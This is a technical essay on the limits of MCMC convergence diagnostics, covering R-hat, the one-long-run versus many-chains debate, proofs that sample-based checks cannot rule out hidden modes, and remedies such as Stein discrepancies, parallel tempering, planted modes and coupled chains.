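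Comparing pairs of chains does not solve this problem, because the difference δ_i − δ_j cancels whatever the two chains share. Matsui Smola applies the same reasoning to Geweke's test, since the early and late parts of a chain can share a discrepancy from the target. Split R-hat has the same weakness.

There is still a good reason to treat disagreement between chains as evidence about bias. Margossian and Gelman ask why a measure of variance should indicate whether the warm-up phase was long enough, when the main purpose of warm-up is to reduce bias. They answer using an idealized sampler that moves from one normal distribution to another. Its squared bias and the part of the variance between chains that comes from their starting points both shrink like e^(−2t), so the user can estimate that part of the variance from the chains and use it to judge how far the squared bias has shrunk.

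In the two-Gaussian example, the variance due to the starting points can shrink long before the bias does. If every chain starts in the upper mode, the chains' positions soon stop depending on where within the mode they began, and this variance drops almost to zero. The bias stays near 5 until the chains have had time to cross to the other mode, which takes on the order of a million steps. If the starts cover both modes, the variance stays large for just as long, so it does track the bias.

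### One long run or several starts

Statisticians have argued for more than thirty years about how to use a fixed amount of computing. In November 1992, *Statistical Science* published the two main positions one after the other. Gelman and Rubin (1992), in *Inference from Iterative Simulation Using Multiple Sequences*, argued for comparing several chains from dispersed starts. Geyer (1992), in *Practical Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, argued for basing all inference on one long run and estimating its random error with standard time-series methods.

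In *Gibbs Sampler Gives False Sense of Security*, Gelman and Rubin give a simple example of the problems with judging convergence from a single chain. The two-Gaussian target is another example, since a second chain at −5 would reveal the mode that a lone chain at +5 misses. Their 1992 derivation, however, uses normal approximations, on the grounds that posterior distributions in real problems are often close to normal after suitable transformations, and a target with two distant peaks is far from normal.

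Geyer set out his objection most fully in his later handbook chapter. Comparing chains from different starts will reliably reveal pseudo-convergence if at least one chain starts in each region where the sampler can get stuck. But Geyer says users are usually doing "black box" MCMC, where they know nothing useful about the target or how the sampler moves beyond what the runs produce. Nobody can then guarantee a start in every such region, and he calls the comparison "worse than useless" because it can inspire confidence in completely wrong results. He adds that the theorems offered in support of such diagnostics show only that a diagnostic will probably indicate convergence if the chain has converged. He considers it more useful to know that a diagnostic will probably detect pseudo-convergence when it occurs, which the theorems do not establish.

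Geyer's second objection is that people who believe in many short runs may never make a run long enough to discover a problem. They also tend to choose widely scattered starting points, most of them poor, and then have to discard the beginning of every short run. Geyer recommends running a chain at least overnight, which means millions or billions of steps in problems that are not too complicated. Only slightly in jest, he suggests starting a run when submitting a paper and letting it continue until the referees reply.

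For the two-Gaussian target, whether this advice works depends on the gap between the peaks. At 1.2 crossings per million steps, a billion-step run would cross the midpoint about 1,200 times, and its average would be close to 0. With peaks at −8 and +8, a run of the same length has less than one chance in 100,000 of crossing even once. Its trace would look as level at the end as after the first minute, and the narrower error bar would make the wrong answer look more secure. Geyer acknowledges that the correlations between a run's draws are a good guide to how well it mixes if the run is already long enough, but that runs that are all far too short contain no information about what length would suffice.

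Running several chains from different starting points can reveal both modes when one long run fails to, because a chain that starts near the far mode doesn't have to cross the gap between them. Two chains in opposite modes produce a huge R-hat within a few hundred steps, whether the modes are at ±5 or ±8. But this only works if the chains reach different modes. If each of four starts is equally likely to lead to either mode, all four chains end up in the same one an eighth of the time, and they are more likely to miss a mode that attracts few starts.

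Scattered starts can reveal a second mode but not its probability. In the case where only one of the four chains sampled the mode at −5, pooling the draws gives that mode a weight of a quarter, when its true weight is a half. A run that crosses between the modes many times estimates the weights correctly.

Dividing the steps among several chains does not always make a crossing less likely. Once chains have settled in the upper mode, their chance of crossing is the same at every step, so one run of a million steps and four runs of 250,000 have the same expected number of crossings, about 1.2. A single run has an advantage when a chain must pass through intermediate modes to reach a distant one. Suppose three modes lie in a row, and a chain has a one-in-a-million chance per step of moving from one to a given neighbour. A run of ten million steps that starts at one end has about a 97% chance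 of reaching the other end. If the same ten million steps are divided into a hundred runs of 100,000, all starting at the first mode, the chance that any of them gets there is only about 36%. Something like this may explain Geyer's stories of late discoveries.

Parallel computing has made this argument less pressing. Geyer reasoned that someone who felt obliged to make hundreds of runs could not let each one continue for weeks. But Margossian and Gelman note that a modern laptop can typically run four or eight chains in parallel. A user can therefore start four chains in different places and give each the overnight run that Geyer wants, which seems better than either strategy alone. This still fails when every chain goes to the same mode and cannot feasibly cross to another. The user then sees the same output as someone whose chains have covered everything.

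### R-hat as a warning light

The statisticians who now maintain R-hat claim much less for it than Geyer's criticism might suggest. In *Maybe it's time to let the old ways die*, Simpson (2019), one of Vehtari's co-authors, calls it a diagnostic, not a proof of convergence, and compares it to the fuel light in a car. A driver should buy petrol when the light comes on, but should still check the gauge and think about the distance driven since the last refill when it is off. Likewise, a user with a low R-hat should still check the ESS, the plots and any warnings specific to the sampler. If nothing looks wrong, Simpson's advice is to hope for the best.

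In a comment on Simpson's post, Gelman agrees that an R-hat near 1 is necessary but not sufficient for convergence, and says that he and Rubin made this point in 1992. He had avoided presenting R-hat as a hypothesis test because he did not regard convergence as a yes-or-no state. He writes that a method cannot reveal more than the information that goes into it. Showing whether that limit applies to every possible calculation on the draws would require a proof. A correct mean does not require an R-hat near 1, since the even split in the two-Gaussian example has a correct mean and an R-hat of 5.9. But the individual chains had not converged, and the user would have no grounds for trusting the average.

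Gelman still considers running several chains by far the most important piece of practical advice, because almost any way of looking at them will then expose gross failures of mixing. That is right for failures that affect the chains differently, which are common enough to make R-hat worth computing, but not for four chains at +5. In *A centipede many times over* (2010), a blog post about Geyer's chapter, Gelman suggests that Geyer may know his models so well that he can guess where trouble will appear and go straight to the right trace plots. A user who knows a model that well isn't really in the black-box situation, and could also use that knowledge to choose better starting points.

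Gelman's strongest reply to the advice about long runs is that they take time away from other work. In the comments on Simpson's post, he guesses that in the years before R-hat, people lost more by running their chains for too long than by stopping too early. While they waited, they could have fitted other models, explored the data and found that their first model was too crude. Margossian and Gelman similarly complain that the fear of a hidden mode can justify endless computing, since no run is long enough to dispel it.

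Margossian and Gelman accept that chains may agree and all be wrong, for example because they all drift towards the same mode. They recommend at least three chains with distinct starts, and point out that running many chains for longer improves the odds of finding a hidden mode. How much this risk matters depends on what the estimate is for. An analyst still comparing rough models can tolerate missing a mode in one of them, because the next model will replace it. When a decision depends on a final figure, a wrong answer does more harm and the analyst has fewer chances to catch it.

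## Could any check computed from the samples prove that nothing was missed?

No check can prove that nothing was missed if its only information about the target comes from the points the sampler evaluates, because a target with a hidden mode and one without can produce exactly the same output.

### Two targets and one set of draws

Suppose two unnormalised densities, h and h′, are equal throughout a region A and differ only on a set D outside it. A Metropolis chain on each target starts at the same point x in A and uses the same random numbers, so both chains propose the same point y. If y is not in D, then h(y)/h(x) equals h′(y)/h′(x), so either both chains accept or both reject, and they begin the next step at the same point. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the runs are identical until a proposal lands in D.

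Now run m chains on each target. Suppose each chain has a probability of at most η of ever proposing a point in D. The probability that at least one of them does so is then at most mη, whether or not the chains are independent. In all other cases the draws are the same for both targets, so any test computed from the draws gives the same answer. Therefore

|P(alarm on h) − P(alarm on h′)| ≤ mη

This applies to R-hat, ESS, trained classifiers and any future test. It still holds if the test uses the density at every proposed point, including the rejected ones, because those values are equal too. If the sampler uses gradients or evaluates intermediate points, those evaluations count as proposals. The points can be texts as well as numbers.

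For example, let h be the normal density with mean 8 and variance 1 for positive x, and zero for negative x. Let h′ equal h for positive x and have a mirror-image peak at −8. The mean is 8 under h and 0 under h′. Chains that stay on the positive side miss nothing under h but miss half the probability under h′. If a chain starts from a draw of h and proposes points uniformly within one unit, it proposes a negative number in about 9 steps out of 100 trillion. For four chains of a million steps each, mη is below 4 in 10 million. A test that raises a false alarm in 5% of runs on h therefore detects the missing half of h′ in at most 5.00004% of runs. With a billion steps per chain, the limit is about 5.04%.

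The missed mass does not appear in the bound, because η depends on where the chains make proposals and not on how high the density is there. If the peak at −8 were 999 times as tall as the other, ε would be 0.999 and the limit would still be 5.00004%.

If proposals often reach D, the bound is too weak to be useful. With peaks at ±5, a chain proposes a negative number about three times in a million steps, so mη is greater than 1 for four such chains. But runs of that length usually find the second mode.

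The same argument shows that an error bar cannot be both narrow and reliable. Suppose a method's intervals contain the true mean in at least 95% of runs on either target. The interval must then contain 0 in at least 95% of runs on h′, and so almost as often on h. It must also contain 8 in at least 95% of runs on h. In at least about 90% of runs on h, then, the interval contains both 0 and 8, even though the chains missed nothing.

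The argument depends on the densities being unnormalised. After normalisation, h′ is half as high as h in A, so a user who knew the normalising constant could tell them apart from one evaluation in A. A user might also notice the second peak in the formula for h′, but both methods use information beyond the samples.

### Finitely many questions with exact answers

If the user knew that the target's mean was 0, four chains around 8 would immediately fail a check of the mean. Matsui Smola examines the limits of this kind of knowledge in a preprint from October 2026, which other researchers have had little time to check. Each check in the preprint compares one function's expectation under the chain's distribution at step t with its expectation under the target. Even if the user knows both exactly, with no sampling noise, no finite list of such checks can certify convergence.

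When the target is the equal mixture with peaks at ±5, chains stuck at +5 pass a check on x² but fail one on x. A single normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 26 passes both checks, yet it puts about 30% of its probability between −2 and 2, where the target has about 0.1%.

The general proof starts with m functions and m + 2 separate regions that all have positive probability under the target. We multiply the target's density in region j by 1 + s·a_j. Keeping the total probability and the m expectations the same gives m + 1 linear equations in the m + 2 unknowns a_j, which always have a solution other than all zeros. We scale that solution so that the largest a_j is 1 in absolute value, and choose s between 0 and 1 so that the density remains positive. The resulting distribution, Q, passes all the checks but differs from the target.

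It remains to show that a valid sampler can have such a distribution. Matsui Smola uses a chain that stays where it is with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise jumps to a fresh draw from the target. This chain converges to the target from any start. If it starts from a draw of Q, its distribution after t steps is

(1 − ρ)^t × Q + (1 − (1 − ρ)^t) × target

Both parts have the correct value for each of the m expectations, so the chain passes every check at every step but never reaches the target exactly.

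This is a strict notion of failure. With ρ = 1/2, less than 10⁻³⁰ of the original discrepancy remains after 100 steps, which is negligible in practice. The theorem matters in practice when ρ is tiny. If ρ is one in a billion, 99.9% of the discrepancy remains after a million steps.

Nonlinear checks do not help if they depend on finitely many expectations, as the variance does. Even infinitely many checks can fail. On a circle with a uniform target, a distribution with density proportional to 1 + ½ sin x has the correct expectation for cos x, cos 2x, cos 3x and so on. A target with K possible states is an exception, because K − 1 suitably chosen expectations determine the distribution. For a sampler over texts, K is far too large for this to be useful.

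This argument and the one about two targets cover different failures. The two-target argument concerns places that the chains never visited. It holds however many calculations are run on the draws, but may fail if a single expectation of the target is known. Matsui Smola's theorem concerns the number of questions. Q has positive density wherever the target does, so a chain can visit every mode and pass every check on the list while spending the wrong share of its time in each mode.

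### How large can the undetected error be?

Each check measures the component in one direction of the discrepancy vector from Matsui Smola's identity. The vector's length is called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

To limit the part that the checks leave unmeasured, some assumption is needed. Matsui Smola ranks the directions by how much the target varies along them, with variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and assumes that the discrepancy lies inside an ellipsoid. Its half-length along the j-th direction is Rλ_j^r, where R sets the overall size and r determines how quickly the axes shrink. The best m checks cover the m longest axes, and the worst error they can miss is the half-length of the next one:

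Rλ_{m+1}^r

No other choice of m checks gives a smaller worst case. The first m + 1 axes span m + 1 dimensions, so m checks leave at least one direction in that space unmeasured, and the ellipsoid extends at least this far in that direction. For a uniform target on a circle with r = 1/2, the worst case falls from 0.11R with 8 checks to 0.0055R with 198.

The difficulty is to justify a value for R. When r = 1/2, R can be the root-mean-square relative error of the chain's density, compared with the target's. Suppose the chain samples correctly from modes that hold 1 − ε of the probability and never visits the rest. Its density relative to the target is 1/(1 − ε) in those modes and 0 elsewhere, which gives

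R = √(ε/(1 − ε))

R is 1 if the chain misses half of the target, and about 10 if it misses 99%. Assuming a limit on R here therefore means assuming a limit on the missed mass. Matsui Smola acknowledges that passing the checklist cannot validate this assumption.

With a justified limit, the user can combine the measured and unmeasured parts. Let M_t be an upper limit on the part that the checks measure at step t, including estimation error, and U_t an upper limit on the rest, such as Rλ_{m+1}^r. The two parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras

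MMD ≤ √(M_t² + U_t²)

If both limits hold at every planned inspection with probability at least 1 − β, so does this bound. Matsui Smola calls the bound anytime-valid because it stays valid even if the user looks repeatedly and stops when it is small enough.

The bound is hard to use in practice. M_t requires estimates of the target's expectations with a known error. In the experiments, these come from independent draws from the target, which MCMC users normally do not have. The experiments also require many independent chains. In tests on logistic regression with four chains, the allowance for random error between chains was 2.44, although the maximum distance between any two distributions is about 1.41 for the kind of function family used. Reducing the allowance below 0.10 would take more than 2,300 chains.

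A refined version uses the sampler's transition rule to lower U_t over time. It requires a starting distribution with a bounded density error relative to the target. This excludes a chain that starts at a fixed point when the target is continuous, because the chain may reject every proposal, which leaves some probability at exactly the starting point after any finite number of steps. Matsui Smola also tried the formulas with R set to 0.8 when the starts were fixed or more spread out than the target, which made that value wrong. On three of the four test targets, the formulas that relied on R gave values below the true discrepancy. This mistake is easy to make because R-hat needs overdispersed starts. Users can estimate from pilot runs which features of the target the sampler explores most slowly, and monitor those. But if all the pilot runs stay in one region, they cannot reveal slow movement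 between that region and another.

The same reasoning limits the effective sample size that a checklist can certify. Let d be the worst bias that can remain in an average over the retained draws after the best m checks pass, and let σ² be the largest variance under the target of any function in the family. The mean squared error can then be as large as d² or more, while the average of N independent draws has a mean squared error of at most σ²/N. The checklist therefore cannot certify more than

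N = σ²/d²

If σ is 1 and d is 0.05, the cap is 400, even when the software reports an ESS of 10,000. The cap holds only if some permitted starting distribution can produce the hidden bias, which Matsui Smola proves only when R is small enough. Since d is proportional to R, calculating the cap requires the same unverified assumption.

### Detecting when a chain has reached its target

Long before these bounds, researchers who simulate queues and other random systems worked on the closely related problem of deciding when a simulation no longer depends on its starting state. In 1992, Asmussen, Glynn and Thorisson proved in *Stationarity Detection in the Initial Transient Problem* that no single rule can do this for every convergent chain with infinitely many states, even if the states can be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Their result covers rules that stop after finitely many steps and use only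 the simulated path and extra random numbers, not the transition probabilities.

Approximate rules also fail. Asmussen and colleagues measure the distance between distributions on a scale from 0 to 2, and no rule can guarantee a sample whose distribution is within any fixed distance below 2 of the target. This holds even if all the chains considered share their transition probabilities with one given chain on an initial block of states. As in the argument with h and h′, a path that has stayed within the block contains no information about states further out, where another chain may have most of its probability.

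They also proved that an algorithm can produce an exact draw from the target without knowing any transition probabilities, provided the chain has a fixed, finite number of states. With two states, the algorithm starts a chain in each, adds random waiting times between steps, and returns the state that its chain took longer to leave. If the rates of leaving states 1 and 2 are a and b, the algorithm returns state 1 with probability b/(a + b), which is that state's probability under the target.

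If regions A and B from the earlier example are the two states, the algorithm correctly returns A 80% of the time, but a single draw takes more than a billion steps on average. The user must also know that B exists and start a chain there. Every state space on a computer is finite, so the positive result applies in principle to any sampler. But the user rarely has a list of all the states, and Asmussen and colleagues warn that most of their algorithms need very long runs.

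### Does it help to know the sampler's rule?

These limits on detection rules depend on hiding the transition probabilities. *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time* (Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel, 2010) gives the diagnostic the complete transition rule, as a logical circuit that takes the current state and some random bits and outputs the next state. The diagnostic has to distinguish a chain that is close to its target by step t from one that is still far away at a later step, ct. For chains in between, either answer is accepted.

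They compare this problem's difficulty with that of known classes of problems. A problem is hard for a class if an efficient algorithm for it would also solve every problem in the class efficiently. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that no efficient algorithms exist for the three classes in the table.

| Question for the diagnostic | What it may assume | Hard for |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chain close to its target by step t from a given start? | The chain mixes within a stated number of steps, t_max | SZK |
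| Is it close by step t from every start? | The same | coNP |
| Is it close by step t from every start? | Only that the chain eventually converges | PSPACE |

One of the hardest problems in SZK (statistical zero knowledge) is deciding whether two sampling programs have nearly the same output distribution or very different ones. Bhatnagar and colleagues turn this into a question about convergence. Their chain stores a current output and a pointer that takes a random value from 1 to k at each step. When the pointer is 1, program one generates a new output, when it is 2, program two does, and otherwise the output stays the same. The chain starts with the pointer at 1, and its target is an equal mixture of the two programs' outputs. If the programs agree, the chain has the right output distribution after one step. If their outputs never overlap, the chain misses half of the target until the pointer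 next selects a program, which takes about k/2 steps. Anyone who could reliably tell these two cases apart could therefore solve the original problem.

This case is close to that of a missed mode, but the promise about t_max weakens it. A user who knows t_max and has time to run the chain for that many steps can do so and needs no diagnostic. The hardness matters if t_max steps would take too long and the user hopes a much shorter run is enough.

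Bhatnagar and colleagues prove hardness for coNP, the class that includes the problem of showing that a logical formula has no solution. They build a chain over all true-or-false assignments to n variables and make it very likely to stay put at any assignment that satisfies the formula. The chain mixes fast from every start if no such assignment exists. If there is one, a chain that starts there takes much longer to leave, and chains that start elsewhere have almost no chance of finding it in the time allowed. But for large n, that assignment has a negligible share of the target's probability, so missing it would barely affect an ordinary average. The result is therefore less relevant to missed mass than its strength suggests.

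With no limit on the mixing time, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Together, the three results show that knowing the rule does not give users an efficient test for every chain, though a particular family of samplers could still have one.

### Estimating the mixing time from one path

The mixing time is the number of steps after which the chain is close to its target distribution from any start. If users could estimate it from the run itself, they could check whether the run was long enough. *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári, 2015) gave the first method that computes a confidence interval for the mixing time from one path alone. The method applies to chains that have finitely many states and are reversible,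 which means that in equilibrium they move from any state i to any state j as often as from j to i.

The required path length depends on two quantities. One is π_min, the target probability of the rarest state. The other is the spectral gap γ, which measures how fast the slowest part of the chain's initial error disappears. Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017), in *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path*, show that, apart from logarithmic factors, a path of about

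1/(π_min × γ)

steps is enough to estimate γ accurately. If regions A and B are the only two states, π_min is 0.2 and γ is 5 in a billion (the sum of the two crossing rates), so the path needs about a billion steps. That is also the average time the chain takes to cross from A to B, so the estimate comes no sooner than the discovery of B.

Any check computed from the samples has some unavoidable limits, as a pair of two-state chains shows. Both chains move from state 1 to state 2 with probability 0.001. From state 2, one chain returns with probability 0.999 and the other with probability 0.5, so their spectral gaps are 1 and about 0.5. A path that starts in state 1 and has fewer than 250 steps has at least a 3/4 chance of never leaving that state, and if it never leaves, it can't be used to tell the two chains apart. Hsu and colleagues use this to prove that any estimator of the gap computed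 from a path with that start and length has at least a 3/8 chance of being off by at least 1/8 for at least one of the two chains.

Their interval remains valid on short paths because the method has a complete list of states. It counts the visits to each state and estimates the probabilities of transitions out of it. The accuracy of these estimates depends on the number of visits, not on how well the chain mixes. The method then calculates the spectral gap of the estimated chain and how far estimation errors could have shifted it. If a listed state has no visits, the error bound for its transitions is infinite, so a missed mode would make the interval uninformative rather than falsely precise.

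For most MCMC problems, nobody can make or use such a list. If a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. The rarest has a probability of at most about 10⁻⁴⁷, so the formula requires at least about 10⁴⁷ steps. With a continuous target, single points have probability zero, so the formula does not apply. Grouping the states into a few regions usually doesn't work either. A region label is a function of the chain's state, and Geyer notes that such a function is usually not itself a Markov chain, so the guarantee no longer holds.

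### Do these theorems matter for ordinary problems?

A practitioner might object that these are worst-case results, and that no adversary designs real models to hide modes from the sampler. That is a reasonable objection to some of the constructions. Matsui Smola's chain takes fresh draws from the target, and anyone who can do that doesn't need MCMC. Few statistical models contain the solution to a hard logic puzzle. Geyer similarly warns that lessons from toy problems may not carry over unless the author says which features resemble real applications.

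By that standard, the pair h and h′ is harder to dismiss, because it needs only separated peaks, short proposals and an unknown normalising constant, all of which occur in practice. The argument limits how much a passed test should change anyone's opinion about a hidden mode, though it gives no estimate of how often real targets have one. If a test passes with probability p on h, it passes with probability at least p − mη on h′, so a pass can multiply the odds in favour of h by at most p/(p − mη). With p = 0.95 and the earlier four chains of a million steps each, the factor is about 1.0000004. A user who gave a hidden peak like the one in h′ a 10% chance before the test should still give it about 10% after a pass.

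η is larger for modes that are easier to reach, and agreement between chains can then be real evidence that none was missed. For example, it is real evidence when each start is equally likely to land in either of two modes.

Matsui Smola also reports an experiment with ordinary regression models fitted to five real datasets, including credit applications and diabetes records. The experiment used a stopping rule based on the refined bound, but assumed that R was 1 and ignored estimation error. The rule stopped 637 of 640 groups of 64 chains because the estimated discrepancy had fallen to the tolerance of 0.10. In 198 of those 637 cases, separate chains indicated that the discrepancy was still clearly above 0.10, and another 136 were inconclusive. The reference samples also came from MCMC, so they carry no guarantee. The experiment did not test for missed modes, but it shows that a rule with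 unjustified assumptions can stop too early on ordinary models.

Someone who has fitted similar models many times may still have good reason to expect a single mode. That reason comes from the form of the model and from earlier results. Agreement among the latest chains adds almost no evidence if they would be unable to reach a second mode. The earlier fits are also weak evidence if they used the same sampler with similar starting points, because they could all have missed the same mode.

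## What can be learned by using more than the samples?

Besides the draws, a user usually has a formula for the target up to a constant, control over the sampler's random numbers and, in Bayesian work, a model that can generate artificial data. The proofs that samples alone are not enough do not apply to checks that use this extra information. Checks that need little of it either fail to expose an unvisited mode or expose only some kinds. To rule out an unvisited mode, the user needs an integral or a proof that covers the whole space.

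### The slope of the density

The easiest thing to add to the samples is the score, the gradient of the log density. The user can compute it without the normalising constant, because the logarithm turns the constant into an added term, which differentiation removes. Gradient-based samplers such as MALA already compute the score at every step.

An identity from the statistician Charles Stein turns the score into a test. Take a one-dimensional target with density p and score s, and any smooth function f that does not grow too fast. Under the target, the average of

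s(x)f(x) + f′(x)

is zero, because p(x) times this expression is the derivative of p(x)f(x), which vanishes at both ends. The user averages the same expression over the draws. If the result is far from zero for some f, the draws do not follow the target. The Stein discrepancy is the largest such average over a family of functions, and the kernelized version uses a family for which the maximum has a closed formula.

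In theory, the kernelized Stein discrepancy can detect any wrong distribution. *Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Stein Sampling in R* (2026) uses a kernel for which Gorham and Mackey proved that if the discrepancy falls to zero as the sample grows, the draws' distribution approaches the target. But a missing mode can produce a nonzero discrepancy that is far too small to measure.

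*Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions* (Wenliang and Kanagawa, 2020) explains why score-based methods can miss an isolated mode. The score of a mixture is an average of its components' scores, each weighted by the probability that the point came from that component. In the target with peaks at ±5, the weight of the peak at −5 is e^(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²², when x = 5. The score there is almost the same as that of a single normal distribution, whether the peak at −5 holds half of the probability or none. The two scores differ noticeably only near 0 and below, where chains stuck at +5 have almost no draws.

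Wenliang and Kanagawa measured the effect with the Fisher divergence, which is half the mean squared difference between two scores. They compared a single normal component with a mixture of that component and a distant one. The divergence was 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ when the distant component held half of the mixture's probability, and only 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ when it held 99.9%. For functions f whose mean square over the draws is at most 1, the Stein discrepancy cannot exceed the square root of twice the divergence, which is about 0.002 in the second case.

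A formal test based on the kernelized Stein discrepancy does no better. Liu, Duncan and Gandy (2023), in *Using Perturbation to Improve Goodness-of-Fit Tests based on Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, took 1,000 independent draws from one component of an equal mixture of two normals and tested them against the full mixture at the 5% level. Once the modes were six or more standard deviations apart, the test rejected in about 5% of repetitions, which is its false-alarm rate. *Controlling Moments with Kernel Stein Discrepancies* (2022) reports that when the draws come from both modes but in the wrong proportions, detecting the error takes a very large sample if the modes are far apart. Tests that tolerate some contamination in the data have even more trouble, according to *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (2024).

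*A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) shows that second derivatives don't help either. If the density is practically zero between two modes, we can multiply it by one constant in the first mode and another in the second without changing any derivative of its logarithm inside either mode. The constants determine how much probability each mode holds, but differentiating the logarithm removes them.

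Liu and colleagues can make the test detect missing modes when they know where the modes are. Before testing the draws, they move them with a transition rule that includes jumps between modes. Draws that already follow the target still follow it after the move, so the false-alarm rate stays under control. For draws from a single mode, the rejection rate sometimes rose from 5% to almost 100%. However, the method must first estimate where the modes are, and it has no jumps designed to reach a mode that this search misses. The user could also simply start a chain at any mode the search finds.

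### Flattened copies of the target

Tempering evaluates the density at points an ordinary chain would not reach. It raises the density h to a power β between 0 and 1, which makes the troughs between peaks shallower. Midway between the peaks at ±5, the density is 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ of its height at a peak. With β = 0.1 that ratio becomes 0.31, so a chain crosses easily.

In parallel tempering, also called replica exchange, several chains run at once on a ladder of β values, from 1 (the real target) down to a small number. From time to time the program proposes that two neighbouring chains exchange their positions. If the chain at β₁ is at x and the chain at β₂ is at y, it accepts the exchange with probability

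min(1, (h(y)/h(x))^(β₁ − β₂))

This rule preserves each chain's target distribution. If a flattened chain reaches a distant mode, its position there can pass from level to level until it reaches the chain at β = 1, so tempering can reveal a mode that ordinary chains would never visit.

Users of tempering often count round trips, in which a position travels from β = 1 to the flattest level and back. If round trips are rare, the ladder has a bottleneck and the coldest chain is receiving little new information. If they are frequent, each return is roughly like a fresh start from the flattest distribution. A hundred round trips that lead to the same two modes are then decent evidence against a third mode that the flattest chain enters often, but poor evidence against one that it hardly ever enters, because positions can make many round trips between the flattest level and the known modes without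 finding it.

Narrow modes cause exactly this problem. Consider two well-separated normal peaks in d dimensions with equal probability, one with standard deviation σ₁ in every direction and the other with a smaller one, σ₂. The narrow peak has to be much taller to hold the same probability, and flattening reduces tall peaks the most. While the peaks remain separate, the ratio of the narrow peak's mass to the wide one's at level β is

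(σ₂/σ₁)^(d(1 − β))

At β = 1 the narrow peak and the wide peak have equal mass, so the ratio of the narrow peak's mass to the wide peak's is 1. If the narrow peak is half as wide and there are 20 dimensions, the ratio falls to about 1 in 1,000 at β = 0.5 and 4 in a million at β = 0.1. A chain at the flattest level therefore almost never enters the narrow peak, even though it holds half of the real target's mass. Wenliang and Kanagawa describe the same weakness, noting that annealing, unlike adding noise, does not preserve the masses of isolated components.

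In 2009, Woodard and colleagues proved that tempering can mix very slowly when a target has both wide and narrow peaks of comparable probability. For two normal peaks of unequal width, the mixing time grows exponentially with the dimension. They also warned that common convergence diagnostics would fail to detect the slow mixing. If parallel tempering finds no new modes, that is therefore stronger evidence against broad hidden modes than against narrow ones.

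### A mode planted on purpose

A user can also test the sampler on a mode whose location is known. The simplest way is to add an artificial peak to the density and run the sampler on the altered target. The share of an added normal peak is unknown if the normalising constant is unknown, but a shifted copy of the whole density avoids this difficulty:

h*(x) = h(x) + a × h(x − s)

The copy has a times the mass of the original, whatever the constant is. With a = 0.25, the copy holds 20% of the altered target's mass. The shift s has to be large enough to separate the copy from the original, and the chains start only in the original.

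If no chain enters the copy, then this sampler, with this computing budget, can miss a mode that holds a fifth of the target's mass and has the same local shape as the real one. If chains enter the copy but spend 3% of their time there instead of 20%, the sampler can find such modes but cannot estimate their mass correctly. R-hat and ESS from the original run do not reveal either problem.

Finding a planted peak is much less informative than missing it. Suppose the real target has two equal peaks, at +8 and −8, and the user doesn't know about the one at −8. The user plants a third peak of the same size at +13. A chain at +8 that moves at most one unit at a time will usually find the planted peak within a few hundred steps, because the gap is only five units wide. Its chance of proposing a negative number is still around 9 in 100 trillion per step, so the sampler passes the test but misses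 half of the real target. Adding the same planted peak to both targets in the earlier proof, where the draws were identical, would not help to distinguish them either.

The user could plant a hundred modes, with places and widths drawn at random by some rule. If the sampler finds 95 of them, it would probably find most modes drawn by the same rule. But a real hidden mode comes from the model and the data, and it may be narrower than any planted one, have a deeper trough around it, or lie in a direction where the rule placed none. We would therefore use planted modes to reject samplers that miss them. They can support an estimate of how likely the sampler is to find a real mode only to the extent that there are independent reasons to think real modes resemble the planted ones.

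### Two chains that meet

Couplings require control over the sampler's random numbers. The user runs two chains, X and Y, and arranges their random choices so that each chain alone behaves like an ordinary run, but the two tend to land on exactly the same point. Once they meet, they stay together.

Jacob, O'Leary and Atchadé (2017), in *Unbiased Markov chain Monte Carlo with couplings*, use such pairs to remove the bias from the starting point. X runs one step ahead of Y, and τ is the step at which X first equals the previous position of Y. For a quantity g and a chosen step k, the estimate is

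g(X_k) + Σ (g(X_t) − g(Y_{t−1})), summed over t from k + 1 to τ − 1

On average, each term in the sum equals the change in the expected value of g between steps t − 1 and t. Adding all the changes after step k to the expected value at step k gives the limit, which is the true average of g under the target. Every term after the meeting is zero, so the sum stops there. Under conditions on the chain and the meeting time, the estimate is unbiased after a finite run.

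An unbiased estimate can still be badly wrong if the chains miss a mode. Jacob and colleagues tried the method on an equal mixture of normal distributions at −4 and +4, where the probability of a value above 3 is about 0.421. With short proposals and widely scattered starting points, 1,000 pairs of chains took an average of 769 steps to meet, and one pair in a hundred took more than about 9,000. The slow pairs had mostly started in different modes. With suitably long runs, the 95% interval for that probability was 0.397 to 0.430.

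They then started every chain close to 10, with a standard deviation of 1. The pairs met after nine steps on average, and 99% met within 35. The interval from 1,000 pairs was 0.799 to 0.816. The chains had quickly met in the upper mode, so the sampler looked excellent from the meeting times even though the estimate was nearly double the true value.

Another 9,000 pairs changed the interval to between −0.353 and 1.595, which includes impossible values for a probability but better reflects the uncertainty. In a few of these pairs, one chain had jumped to the lower mode before meeting the other. These pairs took a very long time to meet and contributed very large corrections. The average over infinitely many pairs is correct only because such rare pairs offset the error in the others, and a user with 1,000 pairs may not see any of them.

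Meeting times therefore reveal separate modes only if the two chains in some pairs are in different modes. Atchadé and Jacob state their main assumption for chains that start from two independent draws from the target. If the target had two equal modes, half of these pairs would start in different modes. In practice, the meeting times depend on starting points that the user chose.

### Artificial data with a known answer

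Many Bayesian models can generate data as well as fit them. The user draws a parameter value θ from the prior and then a data set y from the model with that θ. The pair has the same joint distribution as if y had been drawn first, from its marginal distribution, and θ second, from the posterior for y. So θ is an exact draw from that posterior, obtained without running a chain. If the posterior has a mode that the sampler misses, θ falls into it with probability ε, the mode's posterior mass.

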